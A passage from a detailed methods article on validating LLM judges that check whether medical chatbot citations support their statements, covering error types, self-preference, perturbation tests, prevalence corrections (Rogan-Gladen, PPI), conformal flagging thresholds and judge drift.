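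Sometimes the judge and the annotators disagree because the annotators saw more of the source. Li and colleagues attributed 26.8% of GPT-3.5's errors to this (the second and third categories in their table). Annotators had usually read the whole web page, while the model received only an extract copied from it. If a physician reads a full article and the judge reads only its abstract, they may disagree even when the judge has read the abstract correctly.

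### Knowledge from training

A judge may also pass a statement based on prior knowledge rather than the cited source. In the invented cystitis pair, for example, it could supply the missing nitrofurantoin dose from its training data. Assessors in the TREC study seem to have made the same kind of mistake with familiar topics.

This error is hard to confirm from ordinary results. When a judge accepts the cystitis statement, it may have used its own knowledge or overlooked the dose, and the label is the same in both cases. Yue and colleagues could only suggest prior knowledge as a possible cause of some GPT-4 errors. To confirm the cause, an experiment would have to change the source so that it conflicts with what the model knows. None of the studies of medical judges described here has done this.

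### Why the same model can be lenient or strict

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors in the TREC study. Based on the published counts, it gave a higher support label than the assessor on about 31% of pairs and a lower one on about 13%. But much of this leniency involved the middle label, partial support. If only full support counts as a pass, GPT-4o accepted about 27% of the pairs that the assessors rejected and rejected about 25% of those they accepted.

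On SciFact, by contrast, GPT-4o accepted only 8% of unsupported claims but rejected 54% of supported ones. The two studies used different prompts, labels, sources and annotators, so their results can't show which difference mattered most.

Li and colleagues' results separate two of these influences. They tested GPT-4 with two prompts on ExpertQA, a collection of specialist questions written by experts. Their other comparison used answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Half of the pairs in each test were unsupported.

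| GPT-4's task | False passes, share of all pairs | False alarms, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA, verdict only | 32.8% | 8.0% |
| ExpertQA, reasoning before the verdict | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Bing answers, reasoning before the verdict | 8.0% | 8.6% |

Asking for reasoning made GPT-4 stricter on the same questions. When asked for reasoning on both datasets, it was lenient on ExpertQA and nearly balanced on the Bing answers. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail, its accuracy barely rose, but it made fewer false passes and more false alarms. Leniency therefore depends partly on the prompt and the data, so an evaluator can't assume that a model known to be lenient will be lenient in a new test.

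Including the user's question in the prompt can cause another kind of false alarm. GPT-3.5 sometimes rejected a claim because the source didn't answer the question, even though the source supported the claim.

Errors also depend on the set of labels. VeriFact tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed", and in one of its best configurations it never used "not addressed" for a sentence from a model-written summary. In an example from Chung and colleagues' paper, VeriFact labeled a patient's history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as "not supported" because the retrieved notes didn't mention it. The notes didn't mention vomiting either, but VeriFact labeled that "not addressed", the correct label for both.

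Merging the two labels avoids the problem, but a clinician may still need to know whether the record contradicts a statement or doesn't mention it. Someone should correct a contradicted statement, but an unmentioned one may be new information that belongs in the record.

### Whether judges favor their own model family

Several studies have used the same model, or a closely related one, to write answers and to judge them. In VeriFact, one Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged those statements. If a model rates its own phrasing more favorably, it may mark too many of its own unsupported statements as supported.

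SourceCheckup tested for this bias by comparing GPT-4's agreement with doctors on its own answers and on Claude's, but the test could have missed a large effect. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pairs from each model were unsupported, and that GPT-4 wrongly passed 6 of those from Claude but 12 of its own. If it did equally well on supported pairs, its overall agreement would be only six points lower on its own answers. With only 100 Claude pairs, the study could not rule out a difference of that size.

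*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, offers more suggestive evidence. The models GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 used the title and abstract of each cited paper to judge whether it supported the claim.

| Model that wrote the answers | Citations | Rejected by GLM-5.1 | Rejected by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
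| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |

GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus 4.7 with the other two models' citations but more lenient with its own. It is reasonable to suspect favoritism, which would produce this pattern, but the reversal depends on a difference of eight citations out of 97. There were also no human labels, so Opus 4.7 may have been too harsh on GLM-5.1's citations. The size of any such bias in medical citation judging remains unknown.

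Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough, because different companies' models can share errors. When Thakur and colleagues re-examined pairs where GPT-4o disagreed with assessors who had labeled from scratch, Meta's Llama 3.1 mostly agreed with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60) and not with the assessors (kappa −0.20). An independent person who relabeled the same pairs agreed with GPT-4o much less than Llama did, so some of the models' agreement probably came from a shared tendency, such as overusing "partial support".

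A better test would have two models each write answers and judge both sets, with physicians labeling all the pairs. If each model detects a smaller share of the errors in its own answers than the other model does, favoritism is a likely explanation. Comparing the judges on the same answers matters because one model's errors may be harder to spot.

### Reading the disagreements

An evaluator should read every pair on which the judge and the reference labels differ, along with a sample of pairs on which they agree. Two reviewers should work separately, with the full source and both labels in view but no indication of which label came from the judge. They then assign each disagreement to one of three causes:

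- **The judge:** the source and the instructions clearly favor the reference label. The reviewers record the type of error, such as a missed dose.
- **The physicians:** the source clearly favors the judge's label, perhaps because the physicians overlooked a passage. The evaluator corrects the reference label.
- **The guideline:** the instructions allow both labels, or the physicians and the judge received different instructions. The evaluator settles the rule, changes both sets of instructions, and has the affected pairs labeled again.

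In one task, Jung and colleagues told doctors to reject a statement if the source made a broader claim, but told the judge to accept it if the source's scope was the same or broader. If a source recommends a vaccine for all adults and the statement recommends it for adults over 65, the doctor and the judge could both follow their instructions correctly and choose opposite labels.

When a model disagrees with a human label, reviewers can wrongly blame the label. In an example from Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rejected the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. The researchers blamed the label because they thought the extract couldn't establish the year. But the extract said that by 2026 Ireland would have been absent since a campaign "24 years earlier". Subtracting 24 from 2026 gives 2002, so the label was right and GPT-3.5 had failed to do the subtraction.

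Jin and colleagues' reviewers examined 100 apparent errors from each of two versions of Med-V1 and decided that 68 from one and 71 from the other were not real failures. They found the model's answer acceptable in most of these cases and the claim badly written in a few. The reviewers knew which label was the model's and could read its explanation, which may have made them more sympathetic to it. The sample included equal numbers of errors from five datasets, so the proportions don't apply to Med-V1's errors as a whole.

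### Testing one detail at a time

Disagreements show which errors occurred, but often in numbers too small to give a detection rate for each type. An evaluator can get more examples by changing one detail in pairs that were originally supported:

1. Choose pairs that every physician labeled as supported and that the judge accepted.
2. Change one detail in each pair and leave every other word alone.
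3. Have a physician confirm the correct label for the new pair, because the source may support the altered version elsewhere.
4. Run the judge with its usual prompt, and calculate the share of unsupported pairs it rejects for each type of change.

In Leung and colleagues' test, a judge could reject an altered claim for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Starting with pairs in which the source supports the claim avoids this problem.

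In this invented example, the source text is "In a cohort study of adults with type 2 diabetes, those taking dapagliflozin 10 mg once daily had fewer hospital admissions for heart failure than those not taking it." The statement is "In adults with type 2 diabetes, dapagliflozin 10 mg once daily was associated with fewer hospital admissions for heart failure."

| Type of change | New wording | Correct verdict |
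|---|---|---|
| Dose | "5 mg once daily" | Unsupported |
| Population | "adults with type 1 diabetes" | Unsupported |
| Direction | "more hospital admissions" | Unsupported |
| Cause | "prevented hospital admissions" instead of "was associated with fewer" | Unsupported |
| Related outcome | "fewer deaths from heart failure" | Unsupported |
| Added ending | "heart failure and kidney failure" | Unsupported |
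| Paraphrase | "fewer hospitalizations for cardiac failure" | Supported |
| Dose missing from the source | Delete "10 mg" from the source only | Unsupported |
| Same unusual dose in both texts | Change "10 mg" to "15 mg" in the source and the statement | Supported |

The paraphrase tests whether a judge rejects any unfamiliar wording. Without such controls, a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

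The last two changes test whether the judge relies on knowledge from training instead of the source. The usual dose of dapagliflozin is 10 mg, so a judge that relies on this knowledge may accept the statement even after the dose is removed from the source. It may also reject the statement when the dose is changed to 15 mg in both texts, even though they match. A judge that accepts the statement in both cases may just not be checking doses carefully.

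A useful test needs dozens of pairs for each type of change. If a judge rejects 45 of 50 altered doses, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. Repeating the test helps because verdicts can vary between runs. In Masimov and colleagues' study, one run caught 36% to 41% of the genuine errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

These rates apply to deliberately altered statements. Chatbots make some types of error more often than others, and their mistakes may be subtler than the alterations, so an average across the table would not give the detection rate on real answers. The rate for each error type still helps the evaluator decide what to fix. If the judge catches 48 of 50 altered doses but only 30 of 50 associations rewritten as causes, the evaluator could add a worked example about causation to the prompt, then test the new version on fresh pairs.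 Until the judge catches more of these errors, a physician could check the causal statements.

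## Estimating the true rate of unsupported statements

A judge's errors also distort the estimated overall rate of unsupported statements. Goo and colleagues ran five automated checkers on the same set of cited answers. Four open models had written the answers, some of them inside literature-review systems. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker and the system. On a single sample of 300 citations, AttrScore marked 4.3% as unsupported, GPT-4o 6.7% and the classifier DeBERTa-NLI 17.7%.

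The checkers' results on SciFact's human-labeled claims help to explain the spread:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

When most citations are good, false alarms affect the measured rate of unsupported citations far more than missed errors do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported. A checker that catches all 50 rejects only 25 more citations than one that catches half, but each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 9.5 rejections, because 950 citations are supported. Strict checkers therefore give higher rates largely because they reject more good citations.

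Changing the prompt can have the same effect. On 802 other SciFact claims, AttrScore caught 48% of the unsupported claims with one prompt and 72% with another, with false-alarm rates of 6% and 13%. If 10% of citations were unsupported, the first prompt would flag about 10% of all citations as unsupported and the second about 19%.

Goo and colleagues conclude that rates from two papers are comparable only if both name the same checker and protocol. Even then, the rates may not be comparable, because a checker's error rates can change with the material. At its SciFact false-alarm rate, GPT-4o would have rejected about half of the 300 citations even if all of them were good, but it rejected only 6.7%. The SciFact results therefore explain the order of the three checkers but not the size of their rates. One likely reason for the lower rejection rate is that the models were given the passages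 when they wrote their answers, so their sentences were closer to the sources' wording than SciFact's claims are.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the test's errors in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

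Let θ be the true share of unsupported pairs, D the judge's detection rate and F its false-alarm rate. The judge rejects a share D of the unsupported pairs and a share F of the supported ones, so the total share it rejects is

r = D × θ + F × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (r − F) ÷ (D − F)

Judge A, the made-up judge from the section on agreement, had D = 76.7% and F = 6.4% on 400 labeled pairs. If it rejects 30% of a new set of pairs, the corrected rate is (0.300 − 0.064) ÷ (0.767 − 0.064), or about 34%. If it rejects 10%, the corrected rate is about 5%. At that rate, 1,000 pairs would include about 51 unsupported ones, of which the judge would catch 39. The other 61 of its 100 rejections would be false alarms.

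Judge A's two kinds of error cancel when about 22% of pairs are unsupported. Above that share its raw rate is too low, and below it the raw rate is too high.

If the judge rejects a smaller share of pairs than its false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, and evaluators usually report it as zero. A strongly negative result means that the error rates don't apply to the new pairs. For example, correcting GPT-4o's 6.7% rejection rate with its error rates on SciFact gives −126%.

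### Carrying the uncertainty through

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of θ as

[r(1 − r) ÷ n + θ² × D(1 − D) ÷ U + (1 − θ)² × F(1 − F) ÷ S] ÷ (D − F)²

Here n is the number of pairs that only the judge labeled, and U and S are the numbers of unsupported and supported pairs in the physicians' sample. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate.

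Suppose that judge A labels 10,000 pairs and rejects 30%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from 29.1% to 30.9%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 34%. The full interval, which accounts for those errors, runs from 29% to 38%. If the judge instead rejects 10%, the corrected estimate is 5%, with a full interval of about 1% to 9%. Both full intervals treat the pairs as independent.

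Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labeled ones. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Having the judge label more pairs barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sample the physicians labeled. In the 10% case, 94% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, so the evaluator should use any further physician time on supported pairs. Measuring the detection rate requires unsupported pairs instead. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten pairs of each kind, then using the judge's estimated error rates to decide how many more of each to label.

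### Labeling a sample of the same pairs

If physicians can label a random sample of the pairs under study, the evaluator doesn't need to assume that error rates from elsewhere still apply. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the judge's rate on all the pairs and adds the average difference between the physicians and the judge on the sample:

θ = judge's rate on the unlabeled pairs + (physicians' rate − judge's rate, both on the labeled pairs)

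Suppose the 400 pairs used to measure judge A's error rates were a random sample, and the judge rejected 30% of the 10,000 remaining pairs. On the sample, the physicians called 30% unsupported and the judge rejected 27.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points lower. Adding this difference to the judge's 30% on the remaining pairs gives an estimate of 32.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts with the physicians' rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

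θ = physicians' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabeled pairs − judge's rate on the labeled pairs)

The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance. It is close to 1 for an excellent judge and close to 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate relies almost entirely on the physicians' labels. For judge A, λ is 0.71.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' 400 labels alone | 30.0% | 25.5%–34.5% |
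| Rogan-Gladen | 33.6% | 28.9%–38.3% |
| PPI | 32.5% | 29.1%–35.9% |
| PPI++ | 31.8% | 28.6%–35.0% |

With PPI++, the 400 labels are about as informative as 800 labels without a judge. Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse here than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported pairs, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for Rogan-Gladen to beat the same number of human labels, even in the best case, where half the pairs are unsupported. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, was accurate enough.

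*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on other Chatbot Arena votes, giving them a random 10% of the human labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless. But the judges in this test were poor, with D − F between 0.14 and 0.46. For judge A, where D − F is 0.70, the Rogan-Gladen interval is only about 1.5 times as wide as the PPI++ interval.

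Chen and colleagues also show that, with two labels, a simpler calculation is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. In judge A's sample, 83.6% of the rejected pairs and 9.7% of the accepted pairs were unsupported. Judge A rejected 30% of the 10,000 pairs, so the estimated true rate is 0.30 × 83.6% + 0.70 × 9.7%, or about 32%. This calculation also works when physicians label extra rejected pairs, as long as they choose pairs at random within each group. In the earlier example with 300 labels from each group, it estimates a true rate of 11.4%, compared with the judge's 12%.

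### When each method fails

The two methods rely on different assumptions. Suppose an evaluator reuses judge A's 400 labels for a new set of answers, in which the judge rejects 10% of pairs. PPI adds the same 2.5 points and gives 12.5%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 5%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, Rogan-Gladen is right and PPI corrects in the wrong direction. PPI's correction comes from the labeled sample, where 30% of pairs were unsupported and false passes outnumbered false alarms. Because few pairs in the new set are unsupported, false alarms now outnumber false passes.

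Rogan-Gladen fails when the judge's error rates change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on two small models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a D − F of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
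|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Using the same judge error rates for both models made the raw result worse, and the interval was still too narrow. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the correct leader but overstated its lead. On math questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge's D − F did not differ clearly between them, but sharing error rates still gave Qwen a false lead of 9 points.

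The same thing could happen with citations if one chatbot copies its sources' wording and another paraphrases it, because the judge may wrongly mark paraphrases as unsupported more often. An evaluator who compares two chatbots should therefore have physicians label a sample of statements from each.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier human responses. An evaluator who labels more anticoagulant pairs because earlier ones contained errors breaks that assumption and needs a newer variant of PPI that doesn't require it.

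Neither method corrects the physicians' own mistakes. Both estimate the rate that physicians would have reported if they had labeled every pair.

Fiedler recommends publishing the rate with the judge's two error rates and their intervals, the name of any correction, and whose answers the labels came from. If D − F is small, the claim should be weaker, because trying corrections until one gives a convenient answer would hide the problem.

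### From pairs to whole answers

SourceCheckup reports rates for statements and for whole answers, each of which combines verdicts on several statement-source pairs. A small error rate per pair can therefore produce a large error rate per statement or answer.

Suppose an answer has six supported statements, each with one source, and judge A's errors are independent. The judge accepts all six with probability (1 − 0.064)⁶, or 67%, so it wrongly fails about a third of such answers.

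Under SourceCheckup's rule, an unsupported statement fails only if the judge rejects every source, so listing more sources makes it more likely to pass. If the judge rejects each of three sources independently with probability 0.767, it rejects all three 45% of the time (0.767³), and the statement passes the other 55%.

| Sources listed | Unsupported statement passes | Statement supported by exactly one source fails |
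|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 41% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 55% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.2% |

A chatbot that lists five irrelevant sources would therefore get most of its unsupported statements past this judge.

Real errors are not independent. Suppose that one answer in ten has a badly converted source and a false-alarm rate of 40%, while the rest have a rate of 2.7%. The average false-alarm rate is still 6.4%, but 77% of perfect six-statement answers would pass, compared with 67% if errors were independent. If the judge always made the same decision about all six statements, 94% would pass.

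When the judge's verdicts on different sources are dependent, adding sources also does less to help an unsupported statement pass. A judge that accepts a dose because it is familiar from training may accept it whichever source it sees. If its verdicts on all three sources were always the same, the unsupported statement would pass 23% of the time, as it would with one source.

Since nobody knows the true dependence in advance, an evaluator can't reliably calculate an answer-level correction from pair-level error rates. It is better to have physicians label every pair in a random sample of answers. The evaluator can then work out whether each answer should have passed, compare that with the judge's result, and apply PPI with answers as the unit.

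### SourceCheckup's headline results

Wu and colleagues tested five systems in early 2024:

| System | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude v2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

In the journal version, Wu and colleagues report similar results for GPT-4o with web search, with about 30% of statements unsupported and nearly half of answers not fully supported. The preprint's intervals are narrow (68.5% to 70.3% of statements supported for GPT-4 with search), but they account only for the sampling of questions and answers, not for the judge's errors.

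About 30% is a well-founded minimum for the share of those statements that lacked support. Doctors confirmed 105 of the 110 rejections they checked. If the same share of all rejections was right, at least 29% of statements were unsupported, and any unsupported statements the judge missed would raise that figure. The judge's verdicts may have influenced the doctors, but even if only 85% of rejections were right, the minimum would be 26%.

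How far the true rate exceeds that minimum depends on the accepted statements, which the doctors' check didn't cover:

| Accepted statements that were really unsupported | True share of unsupported statements |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 43% |

The published share of unsupported statements is more likely to be too low than too high. It is too low if more than 2% of the accepted statements were unsupported, which seems likely because the judge's verdicts differed from the doctors' on 12% of pairs in the main test, and a statement passed if the judge accepted just one of its sources.

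The estimate that "nearly half" of answers weren't fully supported is less certain. If 5 in 110 rejections were wrong, the judge wrongly rejected about 103 of the 7,408 statements. In the extreme case where each of these was the only rejection in its answer, the share of answers that weren't fully supported would fall from 46% to 37%. If 5% of accepted statements were unsupported and scattered at random, the share could instead rise to about 60%. Across this range, a large share of answers still had at least one unsupported statement. This conclusion depends only partly on the judge, because over 20% of the answers gave no sources.

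Errors by the judge are also unlikely to explain the advantage of web search. GPT-4's support rate was 27 percentage points higher with search than without it, and far more of its links worked, which the researchers could measure without a judge. But Claude's 3.3-point lead over Mistral could disappear if the share of unsupported statements that the judge wrongly accepted was about 4 percentage points higher for Claude than for Mistral.

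For the weakest systems, much of the reported support could come from unsupported statements that the judge wrongly passed. If the judge passed 10% of Gemini Pro's unsupported statements and failed 2% of its supported ones, the true support rate would be about 5% instead of the reported 14.3%.

GPT-4 with search also fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. Longer answers create more chances for false alarms, but this can't explain such a large difference. Ten extra statements per answer, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, would lower 80% only to about 65%.

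The published data don't allow a full correction of any of these rates. Rogan-Gladen requires the judge's error rates on statements from the system in question, but the main test covered individual pairs from GPT-4 without search. PPI requires labels for accepted statements as well as rejected ones. Labeling a random sample of 300 accepted statements from GPT-4 with search would have been enough. If 15 of them had been unsupported, the corrected rate would have been 33%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if errors were independent.

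## Applying a validated judge to new sources, questions and models

A comparison with physicians' labels measures a judge's error rates for one model version, one prompt, one kind of source and one mix of questions and answers. These rarely all stay the same. A hospital may validate a judge on answers that cite patient-information pages and later use it on answers that cite guideline PDFs, or the model's supplier may update it.

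*PromptOps* (2026) calls a judge's loss of agreement with people "judge drift". This can happen even when the judge stays the same, if the cases it receives change. VeriFact, for example, matched clinicians' labels far less often on summaries written by clinicians than on those written by a model.

### Results on one dataset may not hold on another

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 human-labeled pairs from four of the collections in AttributionBench. Each scorer outputs a number instead of a verdict, so they compared the scorers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of supported pairs accepted against the share of unsupported pairs accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

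AUROC = probability that a random supported pair scores higher than a random unsupported pair, with ties counting as half

A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows three of the eight scorers, along with Claude Opus 4.8, which Ding and colleagues prompted to rate support from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
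| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA. BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, did much better on LFQA than on AttributedQA.

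Why the entailment model failed on LFQA is unclear. Long answers alone don't explain it, because the same model was the best scorer on HAGRID, another collection of long answers, with an AUROC of 0.80. LFQA's sources are also long, averaging about 320 words, but doubling the amount of text the model could process didn't help. Even among sources of similar length, its AUROC was 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. An evaluator could hardly have predicted the failure without labels from LFQA.

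A scorer's results on some collections were also a poor guide to its results on another. Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three collections and used it on the fourth. Its AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best scorer for that collection. Always using MiniCheck, a small trained checker, would have reduced the average gap to 0.04.

Opus 4.8 avoided the worst failures, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.92, but BERTScore did better on two of the four collections. The comparison is also rough. Opus 4.8 rated a sample of 480 pairs, and 72 of them (15%) have no usable score, for reasons not recorded in the saved results. If these were mostly hard pairs, its AUROCs are inflated. Giving every missing pair a score of 0.5 lowers the range to 0.71–0.89. But the prompt included only the first 1,500 characters of each source, probably less than the average LFQA source, so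 Opus 4.8 may have missed some evidence. It seems the safest choice for an unfamiliar collection, but it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and its results still varied too much to skip validation.

None of the four collections is specifically medical. Jin and colleagues combined five biomedical datasets into a benchmark, MedFact-Bench, on which researchers could repeat the audit. Training improved their checker, Med-V1, by 27% to 71% over the models it was built from, depending on the dataset.

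AUROC measures how well a judge ranks claim-source pairs, so a high AUROC on a new collection does not show that the judge's usual threshold works there. On SciFact, Goo and colleagues found nearly equal AUROCs for AttrScore (0.88), GPT-4o (0.87) and DeBERTa-NLI (0.90), but at their usual thresholds DeBERTa-NLI rejected far more of the supported claims than AttrScore did. An evaluator who applies a judge to new material therefore needs to measure its detection rate and false-alarm rate on that material.

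### Whether other models can supply the labels

Those measurements require new physician labels, and agreement between two strong models is not a reliable substitute. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 pairs, 40 from each collection. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). On AttributedQA, they matched 93% and 88% of the human labels, but on ExpertQA only 58% and 63%. On Stanford-GenSearch, the two models agreed with each other even more closely (kappa 0.90), yet their labels still diverged from the human ones.

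Some of the human labels may be wrong, especially on ExpertQA, where all the automatic scorers did badly. But agreement between the models can't show whether the labels or the models are right, because the models may share the same errors.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) also distinguishes consistency from validity. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning and change it when an edit alters what is being judged. Judges that averaged 0.945 on the first test averaged only 0.319 on the second. Models can help find pairs for physicians to review, but agreement among models is a poor replacement for physicians' labels.

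### Flagging individual citations for review

A hospital that uses a judge to flag doubtful citations in live answers for physician review has to decide how low a score must be to flag a citation. Goo and colleagues set this threshold with split-conformal calibration, which limits the average share of unsupported citations that go unflagged. The method needs a judge that scores each pair of statement and cited source, with higher scores meaning that support is more likely.

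1. Collect n pairs that physicians have labeled unsupported, drawn from the kind of answers that the hospital will check.
2. Have the judge score each pair.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a tolerance a, the share of unsupported citations that may go unflagged, and calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up.
5. Use the kth score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

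With 99 calibration pairs and a tolerance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th score.

To prove this, suppose a new unsupported citation comes from the same source of cases as the 99. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The hospital flags it if its rank is 90 or below, which happens with probability 90%. In general, the probability is k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − a because k was rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability, since the rule also flags scores equal to the threshold.

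The rounding and the extra 1 matter when there are few pairs. With 25 calibration pairs and a 90% target, Goo and colleagues caught 92% of unsupported pairs with this rule, but only 85% when they took the 90th percentile of the scores directly. A tolerance of 10% requires at least 9 calibration pairs, and a tolerance of 1% requires at least 99. With fewer pairs, k is larger than n and no threshold exists.

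The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 pairs, the true catch rate of any one threshold is usually between about 83% and 95%, so a hospital that needs to be confident of catching 90% should use more pairs or a lower tolerance.

The proof holds even if the judge is inaccurate. A judge that gave random scores would also catch about 90% of unsupported citations, but only by flagging about 90% of all citations. The judge's accuracy determines how many supported citations physicians have to review.

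The method depends on new unsupported citations resembling the calibration pairs, an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore on 1,375 unsupported pairs from QASA, a set of questions about research papers. They made these pairs by matching an answer with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. They then applied the same thresholds to 71 harder pairs from SciFact, in which the passage was relevant to the claim but contradicted it.

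| Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught, irrelevant passages | Caught, contradicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

At the 90% target, the rule flagged only 3.3% of citations for review in answers from the literature-review system OpenScholar and 6.1% in answers from another, PaperQA2. But the same threshold missed almost two thirds of the contradictions. To catch 90% of them, Goo and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.83, which flagged about 46% of citations. At that threshold, if 50 of 1,000 citations were unsupported, physicians would review about 460 to find 45 of them. Goo and colleagues expect real errors to fall between the two sets in difficulty.

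They recommend recalibrating on at least 200 flagged citations from the system the judge will check. This conflicts with their own proof, which requires unsupported citations drawn whether or not the judge flagged them. If the old threshold is 0.42, every flagged citation scores 0.42 or less, so a threshold calculated from them can't be higher, however many unsupported citations the judge misses. Physicians should instead label a random sample of all citations, and the evaluator should calibrate on those they call unsupported. If 10% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 of them takes about 990 labeled citations. Oversampling flagged citations would reduce the number of labels needed, but it would overrepresent low scores, so the simple ranking rule would no longer apply.

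A prompted judge may cause a problem if it gives only a few round numbers as scores. If the threshold is 0.9 and a third of all citations score exactly 0.9, the hospital must review that entire third or give up the guarantee.

Before flagging a citation, Goo and colleagues' software looks for a better source among the passages the answering model received. It ranks them by shared words and has the judge check the top one. In a test on QASA, the correct passage ranked first 69% of the time. In the real answers, however, most flagged statements had no support in any of the passages. Each replacement also adds a chance that the judge will accept an unsupported statement, and the proof covers only the first check.

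### When to validate again

A simple routine can catch most changes that would make a validation out of date:

1. Keep a frozen set of pairs with physicians' labels, including the full text of each source.
2. Rerun the judge on this set whenever its model or prompt changes, and at fixed intervals if another company runs the model.
3. Have physicians label new pairs when the sources, the questions or the answering system changes.
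4. Hide part of the labels from the people who adjust the judge.

The frozen set shows whether the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that changes in the answering system can't affect old items with fixed labels, so any lasting change in the judge's agreement with those labels must come from the judge. Saving the source text matters because a guideline's web page may change. Labels for support can also stay valid longer than labels for truth, because new evidence may make a saved guideline wrong without changing what its text supports.

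Small changes in a judge are hard to detect. In simulations of a judge that rates chatbot answers, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average ratings by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 frozen items and one rescored after every 20 new answers, Li's method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 frozen items and one rescored after every five answers, it detected the change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on a second dataset.

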